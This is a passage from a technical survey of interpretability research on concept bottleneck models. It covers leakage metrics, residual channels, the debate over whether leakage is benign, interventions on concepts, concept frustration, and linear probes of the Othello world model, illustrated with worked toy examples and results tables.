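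In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) treat irrelevant concepts as a separate cause of leakage, alongside extra information in the units. But the accuracy in the hard column comes entirely from the labels, so it isn't leakage as defined here. The column does show that a long enough list of labels can identify an input quite precisely, even if nobody would accept those labels as reasons for the answer.

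### Measuring leakage

Several measures of leakage use mutual information, including those in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* and in Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, use two measures of this kind. Write $C_i$ for the true value of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ for the model's prediction of it, and $m$ for the number of concepts. Concept-task leakage is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the task label than its true value does, averaged over the concepts:

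$$\frac1m\sum_{i}\big[I(\hat C_i;Y)-I(C_i;Y)\big]$$

Inter-concept leakage is how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do, averaged over all pairs:

$$\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big[I(\hat C_i;\hat C_j)-I(C_i;C_j)\big]$$

In the coin example, concept-task leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines task leakage with the same comparison and argues that some leakage may be useful.

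Kalampalikis and colleagues instead measure leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts, counting negative results as zero. The coin model scores 100% where the best possible is 50%, so its leakage is 50 points. The model with no unit for z had a leakage of more than 15 points. They make an exception for models with a separate channel around the concepts, because these models can legitimately exceed that limit.

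Skirzyński and colleagues compared four kinds of model on pictures of cartoon robots. Each robot belongs to one of two made-up types, depending on its head, feet and other parts. Because they wrote the rule that assigns the types, they know every concept's true value and how it relates to the robot's type.

| Model | How it represents a concept or makes its prediction | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
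|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | One score per concept | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | A learned list of numbers per concept | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic model | A range of possible values per concept | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based model | Learns concepts and label together and predicts the label from the image | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The scores come from one training run, so small differences mean little. The two models with richer representations leaked about twice as much about the task as the standard one. The energy-based model scores near zero because, until someone intervenes, it predicts the robot's type from the image and not from its concepts. Training therefore puts little pressure on its concept units to carry extra information. Choosing this model for its low leakage would mean explaining its answers with units that were not used to produce them.

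Leakage scores can also be low when several units leak information jointly. Suppose a model must tell cats from dogs, which are equally common, and its scores for fur and tail are always 0.8 or 0.9. The two scores are always equal for cats and always different for dogs, with every allowed combination equally likely. Neither score alone helps predict the animal or the other score, so both information measures are zero. But the two scores together identify the animal every time, while the true concepts would allow only a guess, so the accuracy measure gives 50 points.

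The accuracy measure instead fails on data like the X-rays, where the true values of all ten concepts predict the grade far better than any of the models do. A jointly trained model would show no excess accuracy there, even if each of its units leaked as badly as it did alone. To use the measure, researchers also need to know the best accuracy possible from the true concepts, which they rarely do outside artificial data.

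A more direct test is to give a model back its own answers. Each concept score becomes a plain yes or no, according to the side of 0.5 it was already on, so the model's opinion about the concepts stays the same. In the coin example, this would turn both 0.9 and 0.7 into 1 and cut accuracy from 100% to 50%. Skirzyński and colleagues did this for the robots whose predicted type was most likely to change:

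| Concept list and model | Change after the model's own answers | Change after the true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts that people would list, standard bottleneck | 0.0 points | +27.7 points |
| Concepts that people would list, concept embedding model | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Concepts that people would list, probabilistic model | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| Concepts written by a language model, standard design with automatic labels | −7.8 | −7.8 |

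The standard bottleneck lost no accuracy in the first row, although its units had some concept-task leakage. Its task half was trained on the true labels, as in independent training. When a language model wrote the concepts, the true answers lowered accuracy as much as the model's own answers did, which suggests that accuracy had depended on something other than whether the concepts were present.

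Some of these losses may have a cause other than leakage. For the model in the last row, an answer of "yes" sets the score to its 95th percentile in the training data, and "no" sets it to the 5th. Several scores at these extremes could form a combination the task half has never received, which is the same problem as with unnatural edits. The test also cannot distinguish leaked information from legitimate uncertainty about a concept, because rounding removes both.

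### Whether there was ever a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the definition of these models. The concept loss rewards a unit for holding all the information about its concept, which makes the unit statistically sufficient. The loss doesn't penalize the unit for holding other information too, so the unit need not be minimal. A unit is a real number, and with enough decimal places it could encode the entire input while still predicting its concept perfectly.

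The same argument applies to interventions. If a researcher wants to set C to 1 in the coin example, a value of 0.9 would also imply that Y is 1, and 0.7 that Y is 0. A unit that carries more than its concept has no single value that means only "present". Almudévar and colleagues note that the usual percentile settings are a workaround for this.

They propose adding a third term to the training objective, alongside the task loss and the concept loss. It penalizes

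$$I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)$$

which is the information that unit $Z_j$ carries about the input $X$ once the concept's label $C_j$ is known. For the leaky coin unit this is 1 bit, because among inputs with C = 1 the unit still separates those at 0.9 from those at 0.7. The penalty is zero only if the unit behaves the same way for all inputs with the same label.

In practice, a yes-or-no concept has two fixed targets, 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". Training adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the unit's value and penalizes the squared distance between the value before the noise and its target. Suppose a unit encodes Y by using 3.1 and 2.9 instead of 3. The best guess about Y from the noisy value would be right only 54% of the time. Using 4 and 2 would raise that to 84%, but the penalty would be 100 times as large. Without noise, a tiny gap could carry all the information about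 Y with almost no penalty.

This addresses the cause more directly than rounding does, and it still allows joint training. But it adds another weight to choose, the strength of the penalty, and a weak penalty will let some leakage through. A unit with no leakage can also detect its concept from the wrong part of the input. For example, a unit that infers a bird's wing pattern from its beak meets the condition as long as it gives the same value to every bird with the same label.

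The title also slightly overstates the case. Without the constraint, units may carry more than their concepts, and the digit experiment shows that they do even when nothing rewards it. Whether the extra information affects the answers depends on how the task half learned to use the units.

### Random concept vectors

Many recent models use CLIP instead of training concept units. CLIP turns images and phrases into comparable lists of numbers. An image's score for "has wings" is the similarity between its list and the phrase's list, and a linear layer predicts the class from all the scores. Each phrase therefore acts as a direction, like a row of a concept dictionary.

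Suppose a linear classifier can separate the classes using the $d$ numbers in each image's list. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) proves that, with high probability, a linear classifier can still separate them using only the scores along randomly chosen directions, once the number of directions is on the order of $d$.

The tiny language model from the first section, where $d$ is 2, shows why. Take two directions that have nothing to do with sarcasm and call them "doors", (1, 1), and "body paint", (2, 0). The sarcasm direction is a combination of them:

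$$(3,-1)=2\times(2,0)-1\times(1,1)$$

So twice the "body paint" score minus the "doors" score equals the sarcasm score. "Great, another Monday meeting" has the activation (3, 1), which scores 6 for body paint and 4 for doors, and 2 × 6 − 4 = 8, as before. Any two directions that do not lie on the same line would work. A model built this way would detect sarcasm perfectly, but the labels used to explain its predictions would refer only to cars.

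In practice, far fewer than $d$ directions can be enough. Wang and Paschke used a version of CLIP with 512 numbers per image and compared concepts selected for the task with the same number of random phrases from a dictionary:

| Images | Concepts | Accuracy, random phrases | Accuracy, selected concepts | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 kinds of object | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 1.9% |
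| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of object | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 3.6% |
| UCF-101, human actions | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 6.9% |
| CUB-200, bird species | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 24.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 kinds of object | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 1.6% |

A classifier that used all 512 numbers directly reached 94.6% on CIFAR-10. Another method of selecting concepts reached 91.2%, so 60 well-chosen concepts improved accuracy by only about two percentage points over 60 arbitrary ones. Reporting only the 90.9% would make it seem that the concepts explain the classes. On the bird species, however, the selected concepts improved accuracy by about 13 points, so their content clearly mattered.

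Wang and Paschke's own model arranges the classes in a tree and gives each branching point a small set of concepts. Random phrases work less well in this design because each branching point needs enough of them to separate its own groups. On CIFAR-10, the model scored 76.5% with random phrases and 91.6% with selected concepts. Selection improves accuracy more here than in the flat models, but partly because the tree makes random phrases perform worse.

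A small gain over random phrases shows that a model's accuracy could have arisen without the meaning of its selected concepts, though it does not prove that the model ignores that meaning. The comparison works like a control task for a whole list of concepts, and accuracy should be reported with it for the same reason that a probe's accuracy should be reported with its selectivity. The comparison is especially important for large dictionaries, because once a dictionary's rows span the activation space, a linear predictor that may use all of the scores can reproduce any linear function of the activations, whatever the rows are called. Limiting each prediction to a few concepts weakens this effect. When Wang and Paschke forced a flat model to rely on fewer of its 60 random phrases, its accuracy generally fell.

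## Incomplete concept lists and the defense of leakage

A concept list is complete for a task if, once someone knows which of its concepts are present, the input reveals nothing more about the answer. With $C$ standing for all the labels together, this means

$$I(Y;X\mid C)=0$$

Suppose a model has to decide whether a photograph shows a reptile, and its only labeled concepts are "has four legs" and "lays eggs". Four kinds of animal appear equally often:

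| Animal | Four legs? | Lays eggs? | Scales? (no label) | Reptile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Frog | yes | yes | no | no |
| Grass snake | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Dog | yes | no | no | no |

The labels determine the answer for snakes and dogs. Lizards and frogs have the same labels, so for half of the photographs the labels leave 1 bit of uncertainty that the photograph would remove. $I(Y;X\mid C)$ is therefore 0.5 bits, and a model that relies only on the labels can be right at most 75% of the time. Adding a label for scales would make the list complete.

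Espinosa Zarlenga also uses the missing label for scales as an example, and argues that such gaps are normal. Labeling is expensive, and people rarely know in advance which concepts a task will need. Models built on automatic labels still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their lists leave something out. Automatic pipelines also cannot list a concept that has no name. The cleaned bird labels are unusually complete, because each species has its own combination of the 112 labels.

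### Lose accuracy, leak or add a channel

A model with an incomplete concept list can rely on the labels alone and lose accuracy, or its labeled units can leak extra information, for instance by scoring "four legs" at 0.9 for lizards and 0.8 for frogs. Its designers can instead add a residual, a separate channel for what the labels leave out, such as a free unit that ends up tracking scales.

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) shows that many designs with a residual share one structure. One part of the model predicts the concepts, another computes the residual from the input, and a third predicts the answer from both. The residual can be a list of free numbers, a single number added to the answer's score, or a choice among learned rules.

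A residual may do more than fill gaps in the list. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two labeled concepts is present. The list is complete, but a task half that only adds up weighted scores cannot compute this answer. The residual can help by carrying "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". A complete list therefore does not guarantee that a model relies on it. Havasi and colleagues proposed scoring a list by the share of the available information about the answer that it holds, which is 50% in the reptile example. Debot and Marra point out that this score can be 100% for a model that ignores its labeled units and uses only the residual.

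An alternative test replaces the residual with a value that does not depend on the input and counts how often the model's prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low on this test, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the labels gave both digits. Scores rose when training penalized the difference between predictions made with and without the residual. In one model that judged whether a celebrity in a photograph was young, accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it, and the penalty shifted the largest weights from free units to concepts such as gray hair.

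### The argument for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's defense has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Concept lists for real tasks are usually incomplete.
2. A model that gives up a lot of accuracy is impractical.
3. Information that the labels lack must therefore reach the answer some other way.
4. This information need not interfere with interventions if it stays apart from whatever an intervention edits.
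5. So designers should control leakage and stop trying to eliminate it.

Critics of leakage accept the first premise. Almudévar and colleagues, for example, also describe incomplete lists as typical of real-world data. The third premise follows from the definition of completeness if the first two are true. Whether the second is true depends on what the model is for. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people cared more about accuracy than interpretability, but someone auditing a medical model might prefer a less accurate one if they could trace each of its answers to named concepts.

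Part of the dispute is about what "leakage" means. Espinosa Zarlenga counts a residual as leakage, while in the coin and digit examples the extra information was inside the labeled units. Someone could object to hidden information in a unit called "four legs" and still accept a separate channel marked "unlabeled".

The fourth premise needs a more exact statement. Suppose each concept's representation $\hat C_i$ consists of a part $\bar C_i$, which an intervention edits, and a remainder $R_i$, and let $R$ be all the remainders together. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

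$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

$$\text{Localization:}\quad I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

Here $-i$ means every concept except $i$. Sufficiency means the remainders contain all the information about the answer that the labels lack. Localization means the editable part adds as much information about the answer as the true concept would.

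For example, suppose a model has to predict the total score from two fair coins. Heads is worth 1 point on the first coin and 3 points on the second, and only the first coin has a label. Knowing the first coin leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the total, so a residual that records the second coin is sufficient. Localization also holds because the labeled unit supplies the other bit. If the residual recorded both coins, localization would fail because the task half could ignore the labeled unit, and editing that unit might change nothing.

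To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb E\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\big]$$

This is the task loss after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. For a flexible enough task half, the lowest value it can reach is

$$H(Y\mid C,R)=H(Y\mid C)-I(Y;R\mid C)$$

Training cannot change $H(Y\mid C)$, so lowering the loss means increasing $I(Y;R\mid C)$, which is what sufficiency requires. But the proof assumes that interventions are already localized. Espinosa Zarlenga offers only a hypothesis for localization itself, which is that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the place where its true value appears is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

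### Bird species from 22 concepts

The main experiment used the bird photographs with most of the labels removed. The 112 labels fall into 28 groups, such as wing color and size. Espinosa Zarlenga kept seven groups at random, which left 22 concepts to distinguish 200 species. One model had those 22 labeled units plus 500 free ones and was trained with the new loss. The non-leaky comparison model used independent training.

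| Measure | Non-leaky model | Model with 500 free units |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at naming the species | 47.61% | 73.31% |
| Concept score (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) | 93.90 | 93.65 |

Correcting concepts also worked well in the model with free units. Without the new loss, corrections hardly improved the accuracy of a model with this many free units. When the concept list was complete, corrections helped even models trained without the loss, though generally less than they helped the non-leaky model. So incompleteness seems to cause much of the trouble that critics attribute to leakage.

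Espinosa Zarlenga then compared how the models use their concepts. In both, the task half is linear, so each species has a weight for every unit. On average, 4.31 of the five units with the largest weights for a species in the model with free units were also in the non-leaky model's top five. Two training runs of the non-leaky model had 4.45 in common. Without the new loss, the overlap was only 2.01. Given such a high overlap among 522 units, Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone who calls the non-leaky model interpretable should not also call the model with free units interpretable.

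One reason is that the comparison leaves out small weights, whose combined effect can be large. Suppose every unit ranges from 0 to 1. Five concepts with weights of 2 can add at most 10 points to a species' score, while 500 free units with weights of 0.1 can add up to 50. The five largest weights would all belong to concepts, but the free units could still determine the answer. The gain of almost 26 points in accuracy suggests that they often do. Debot and Marra's test, which switches the residual off, would measure this directly.

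The new loss also made leaky models more responsive to corrections on four other sets of concept labels, at least when an edit left the leaked information in place. On one of these sets, which included only nine of 85 animal attributes, some models whose edits overwrite that information started out more accurate than the non-leaky model but lost accuracy as someone corrected their concepts.

### A network steered through assigned neurons

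Espinosa Zarlenga also trained a bird classifier without a concept loss, so nothing penalized it for getting a concept wrong. Before training, each of 22 neurons near the output was assigned a concept. During training, the new loss measured how well the network named the species when those neurons were overwritten with the true concept labels. After training, setting the neurons to the true values improved the network's accuracy. Without these interventions, the neurons predicted their concepts with a score of 80.79, although training had never compared their values with the labels.

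This training reshaped the network, because the labels entered through the overwritten values and nothing about an ordinary bird classifier would put wing color in a particular neuron. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that networks trained without labels sort birds this way. It does show that training can give a network a category without a loss that explicitly targets it.

It is less clear whether the labels describe the reshaped network. The layers after the assigned neurons respond usefully when those neurons are set to the true values, so the labels describe fairly well how those layers treat an edit. The labels describe the values the network computes for those neurons less well, since its score of 80.79 is far below the 93.65 of the model trained with a concept loss. A researcher who only steered the network could easily miss this difference.

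### What the usual measures leave out

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that critics who say leakage makes models uninterpretable are making an unfalsifiable claim unless they define "interpretable". The defense therefore uses measures common in earlier work: concept accuracy, response to interventions, and the weights in the task half. Espinosa Zarlenga describes these as proxies and does not claim that they settle what interpretability is.

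Critics distrust these measures. If Almudévar and colleagues are right that units can carry information beyond their concepts, equal concept scores cannot show that two models are equally free of leakage. Debot and Marra similarly argue that a model can respond strongly to interventions that correct its concepts while still relying heavily on its residual. Their test counts the predictions that change without the residual, which provides the kind of falsifiable definition Espinosa Zarlenga asks for.

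Espinosa Zarlenga also replies that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. This seems wrong for models that don't leak. In the reptile example, a model that uses only the labels has to give lizards and frogs the same answer. The labels fully explain why the model gave that answer, even though they don't explain why a lizard is a reptile. With a residual, the model can tell the animals apart, but the labels no longer explain how. Espinosa Zarlenga's claim that a partial explanation of an accurate model can still be useful is more plausible.

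The defense also sets aside shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a pattern that happens to predict the answer in its training data. For example, a model might recognize gulls by the sea behind them. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this a serious concern but notes that it affects all neural networks. It does, but one reason to build a model around named concepts is to make shortcuts easier to see. If the list has no label for the background, a strict bottleneck limits how the background can influence the answer. A free residual can pass information about the background to the answer without it showing in the concept scores.

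A residual can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) added noise to bird photographs and then corrected the models' concepts. Once every concept was correct, a standard bottleneck was as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers, stayed significantly less accurate on the noisy ones because correcting its concepts left in place the extra information that the noise had corrupted.

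Their remedy multiplies the residual by $1-H(\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability of the concept and $H$ is its uncertainty in bits, so the residual shrinks as the prediction becomes less certain. The residual disappears at a probability of 0.5, and about 53% of it remains at 0.9. This works to the extent that unfamiliar inputs make predictions less certain, as they did in these tests, but a confident wrong prediction would leave most of the residual in place.

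### Correct edits that make the answer worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, test the defense most directly in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). They prove that a model can satisfy localization exactly and sufficiency arbitrarily closely, and still give worse answers after someone corrects its concepts.

Their proof works on the two coins. Suppose the labeled unit is wrong about the first coin 1% of the time. The residual is 0 if the unit's value matches the second coin and 1 if it differs, so the task half can always work out the second coin from the two together. Now let the first coin be heads and the second tails, for a true total of 1, and suppose the unit wrongly reads tails:

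| | Labeled unit | Residual | Second coin, as inferred | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | tails | 0 (same) | tails | 0 |
| After the correction | heads | 0 (same) | heads | 4 |

Correcting the unit increased the prediction's error from 1 to 3, because the residual stayed the same and led the task half to infer the wrong result for the second coin. Averaged over all tosses, the squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.09. This happens even though localization holds exactly and the residual supplies 0.92 of the 1 bit needed for sufficiency. Making the second coin worth more would make the error arbitrarily large.

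Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that the two conditions cannot guarantee useful interventions, because the result also depends on the task half. The new loss would also penalize this model, which does worse with the true value. But the loss covers only the case where someone corrects every concept, and people will usually correct only a few.

Verghese and colleagues tested those partial corrections with 80 different lists of 50 bird attributes, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the loss from the defense, correcting all 50 improved the average prediction slightly. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average task loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a penalty whenever correcting one more concept made the prediction worse cut that share to 51.4%.

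The harm behind these percentages was small. Verghese and colleagues counted any increase in loss above 0.00000001, and the largest increase for each list averaged 0.0054 before the new penalty and 0.0004 after it. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. The results show that good behavior after a full correction does not guarantee good behavior after a partial one, but they do not show that partial corrections were dangerous on this bird task. Harm was greater for lists that left more of the task unexplained.

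### When a missing concept makes the others disagree

A residual could add the missing concepts discussed so far without disturbing the rest of the list. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) argue that a missing concept can also make the known ones appear to contradict each other.

They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distance from the North Pole and its distance from the South Pole. On the surface, moving toward one pole means moving away from the other, but a traveler who goes underground can get closer to both. Both distances are still correct, but the expected relation between them no longer holds. A residual could encode depth and make a model's predictions accurate, but the flatworlder would still misunderstand how the two distances relate.

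Parisini and colleagues test for this using the signs of relations. The two distances are negatively related to each other, and each is negatively related to depth. These signs conflict, because two quantities that are both negatively related to a third should tend to rise and fall together. In general, two known concepts and an unlabeled direction are frustrated if the sign of the relation between the concepts differs from the product of the signs of their relations with the direction.

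To look for such conflicts, they train three models on the same activations. A concept bottleneck model provides directions for the known concepts, a sparse autoencoder provides unlabeled directions, and an ordinary network predicts the answer. They then compare directions by their effect on the ordinary network's answer. The similarity between a known direction $q$ and an unlabeled direction $d$ is

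$$\frac{q^{\top}\bar F d}{\sqrt{q^{\top}\bar F q}\,\sqrt{d^{\top}\bar F d}},\qquad \bar F=\text{average of } p(1-p)\,g\,g^{\top}$$

where $p$ is the probability the ordinary network gives to "yes" and $g$ is the direction that raises its score fastest. They average over inputs where $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8, since small changes there are most likely to alter the answer.

In 50 simulations, the average frustration score was 0.198 on a round Earth and 0.126 on a flat one, where depth should not cause a conflict. Ordinary similarity between directions did not separate the two cases. Because the flat-Earth score was fairly high, a single score would be hard to interpret without a comparison.

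The score can detect frustration only if the direction that matters changes from one input to another. If the same direction $g$ matters for every input, any two directions that affect the answer have a similarity of 1 or −1, depending on whether they push the answer the same way or opposite ways, and three such relations can never conflict.

This affects their larger test on 600 artificial datasets. The best possible predictor for that data has a single fixed direction, so any frustration score above zero must come from the trained network departing from it. Bottleneck models were 78.3% accurate when the missing concepts were unrelated to the known ones, 71.8% when they were related without conflict, and 69.9% when they conflicted. Most of the drop therefore came when the concepts were related, and conflict added about two points. An ordinary network scored about 93.5% in all three cases.

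They also compared a bottleneck model that had two concepts with one that added a third, on two real tasks. For detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, the first two concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the third was sentiment intensity. For telling gulls from terns, the first two were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the third was a solid wing pattern.

| Task | Frustration, two concepts | Frustration, three concepts | Accuracy, two concepts | Accuracy, three concepts |
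|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.045 | 0.005 | 72.8% | 80.5% |
| Gulls and terns | 0.068 | 0.006 | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Frustration fell by a barely significant amount on each task (p = 0.0488 for both), and the gains in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.058 and 0.097). Each test compared ten training runs that shared most of their data, so the true p-values are probably higher. Parisini and colleagues also chose the third concept in advance because its correlations with the other two conflicted. The experiments suggest that adding a known missing concept can reduce the conflict, but they do not show that the method can find one nobody has thought of.

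## Whether the labels match the model's own categories

A concept list can include every concept needed for a task and still divide the inputs differently from how the model does. The board game Othello is an unusually clear case because researchers know what is on the board at every move and can label it in more than one way. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color.

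### Black and white, or mine and yours

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model to predict legal Othello moves. It trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as "D3, E3", with no mention of colors, rules or a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe was wrong at least 20.4% of the time in every layer. A probe with an extra layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the model seemed to store the board in a non-linear form.

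Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the model and changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, so a disc that never flips still switches labels on every turn. They report these accuracies, which for the older labels differ a little from the original ones:

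| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A toy example with two numbers shows why the labels matter. Suppose the first number is 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and the second is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's.

| Disc | Player to move | Activation |
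|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | (1, 1) |
| White | Black | (−1, 1) |
| White | White | (1, −1) |
| Black | White | (−1, −1) |

The first number alone separates "mine" discs from "yours". A disc is black when the two numbers have the same sign, which only a non-linear probe can detect. For this model, "black" is the contrived category, like the earlier one that combined sarcasm with the time of day.

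The linear probe for black and white, which scored 75%, had apparently learned little about color. Averaged over a game, a little under half of the squares are empty, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed at the colors would be right about 73% of the time. Li and colleagues' linear probes scored roughly the same on an untrained network.

Both teams also edited the board inside the model. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their non-linear probe reported a different board. Nanda and colleagues simply added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" in each layer. They compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, and counted both missing and extra moves as errors:

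| Change to one square | Average errors, no edit | Edit through the non-linear probe | Edit along a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The edits show that the model uses the board, but they give little reason to prefer one set of labels over the other. On any single turn, changing a black disc to white is the same as changing "mine" to "yours" or "yours" to "mine". The better evidence for "mine" and "yours" is that one direction works on both players' turns. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the parts of the model that copy information from earlier moves, attended only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves.

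They take the case as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions". They add that the model's categories make sense in hindsight, since the game is the same for both players. "Mine" and "yours" are also human categories that any Othello player would understand, so Li and colleagues had picked the wrong human categories.

### Later work on the Othello model

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found linear board representations in much smaller Othello models. A model with one layer and one attention head played legal moves about 95% of the time. Edits to a model with four layers and one head worked about as well as edits to the original. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to larger families of language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and also concluded that they learn the layout of the board.

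But the labels for the squares leave some things out. Nanda and colleagues found an unexpected direction for discs that had just flipped. When they subtracted it for one disc, the errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, so the model makes some use of it. They also found that from about the middle of a game, the model often computes the legal moves before the layer where the whole board becomes readable. It may be using shortcuts that don't need the whole board, although edits to the board still worked late in the game.

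A list of separate labels can also hide how the labels relate. With three labels for each of 64 squares, the linear probe has 192 directions, and nothing in the list connects "C4 is mine" with "C5 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that gives each square $s$ one list of numbers, $r_s$, and each state $c$ (mine, yours or empty) another, $f_c$. It computes a matrix $B$ from the activation and scores each combination as

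$$\text{score}(s,c)=r_s^{\top}B\,f_c$$

This probe was 99% accurate with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear one. Combining its parts also recovered the directions the linear probe had learned separately, and edits made with either probe left almost no errors. Lee and colleagues suggest that separate directions may be projections of a richer structure.

However, the saving is smaller than it looks. Only the differences between a square's three scores matter, so two directions per square, or 128 in all, would have been enough. The new probe reads 104 directions and still needs 52 numbers to describe each square, so the squares share some structure, but not much.

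A more serious problem appears in a version of the model that Li and colleagues trained on championship games. Their non-linear probe could read the board from it with an error rate as low as 9.4%. But *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a later finding by Vafa and colleagues that this version does not treat identical boards as the same state. It may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same position. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones also made it produce mostly invalid games. The probe could read the board state, but the model did not group games by it. Researchers can find this kind of mismatch, which probe accuracy doesn't reveal, by comparing inputs that share a label but look different on the surface.

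### Adding by rotation

In Othello, the right categories had familiar names. The network mentioned earlier that learned clock arithmetic with a Fourier transform is a harder case. A toy version shows how such a method works. Place the numbers 0 to 11 on a circle, with each number $a$ at an angle of $150a$ degrees, and let the activation be the two coordinates of that point:

$$a\;\mapsto\;\big(\cos(150a^\circ),\ \sin(150a^\circ)\big)$$

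To add two numbers, add their angles. The number 9 is at 1,350°, which is 270° after removing full turns, and 5 is at 750°, or 30°. Together they make 300°, which is where 2 is, and on a clock 9 plus 5 is indeed 2. A network can do this using only multiplication and addition, because

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

and a similar rule gives the sine. A full Fourier transform combines several circles, each with a different step between one number and the next.

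The first coordinate of these activations is positive for 0, 2, 5, 7 and 10, a group that most people would never think to label. Suppose a researcher looks for familiar concepts instead. Difference-in-means finds no direction for "even", because the even numbers and the odd numbers are each spaced evenly around the circle, so both groups average to (0, 0). For "less than 6", a linear probe can sort 8 of the 12 numbers correctly, when guessing would get 6, so the researcher might mistakenly conclude that the network roughly represents size.

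### How the labeled examples shape the answer

Even with a fixed vocabulary, the result depends on which examples carry the labels. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one network with two sets of labeled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They first predicted its answers from the concepts that people had marked in each photograph:

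| Scene | Main concepts, using ADE20k | Main concepts, using Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Cornfield | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

A method that names individual neurons had a similar problem. Of the 123 neurons it named with both ADE20k and Pascal, 60 received very different names. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

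Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained a classifier for each of 32 concepts on each set and compared the resulting directions. The directions for "rock" detected rocks with a score of 0.93 in ADE20k and 0.83 in Pascal, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the similarity between the two directions was −0.02, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular. The average similarity over all 32 concepts was below 0.1. The researchers suspect that the directions differ because the sets contain different mixes of photographs. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the photographs in Pascal and 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

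Low similarity doesn't prove that the two directions track different things, since training may tilt a classifier's direction to cancel out other variation in the photographs. Still, a dictionary's "rock" row depends heavily on which dataset supplied the photographs of rocks. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend labeling examples that resemble the model's training data.

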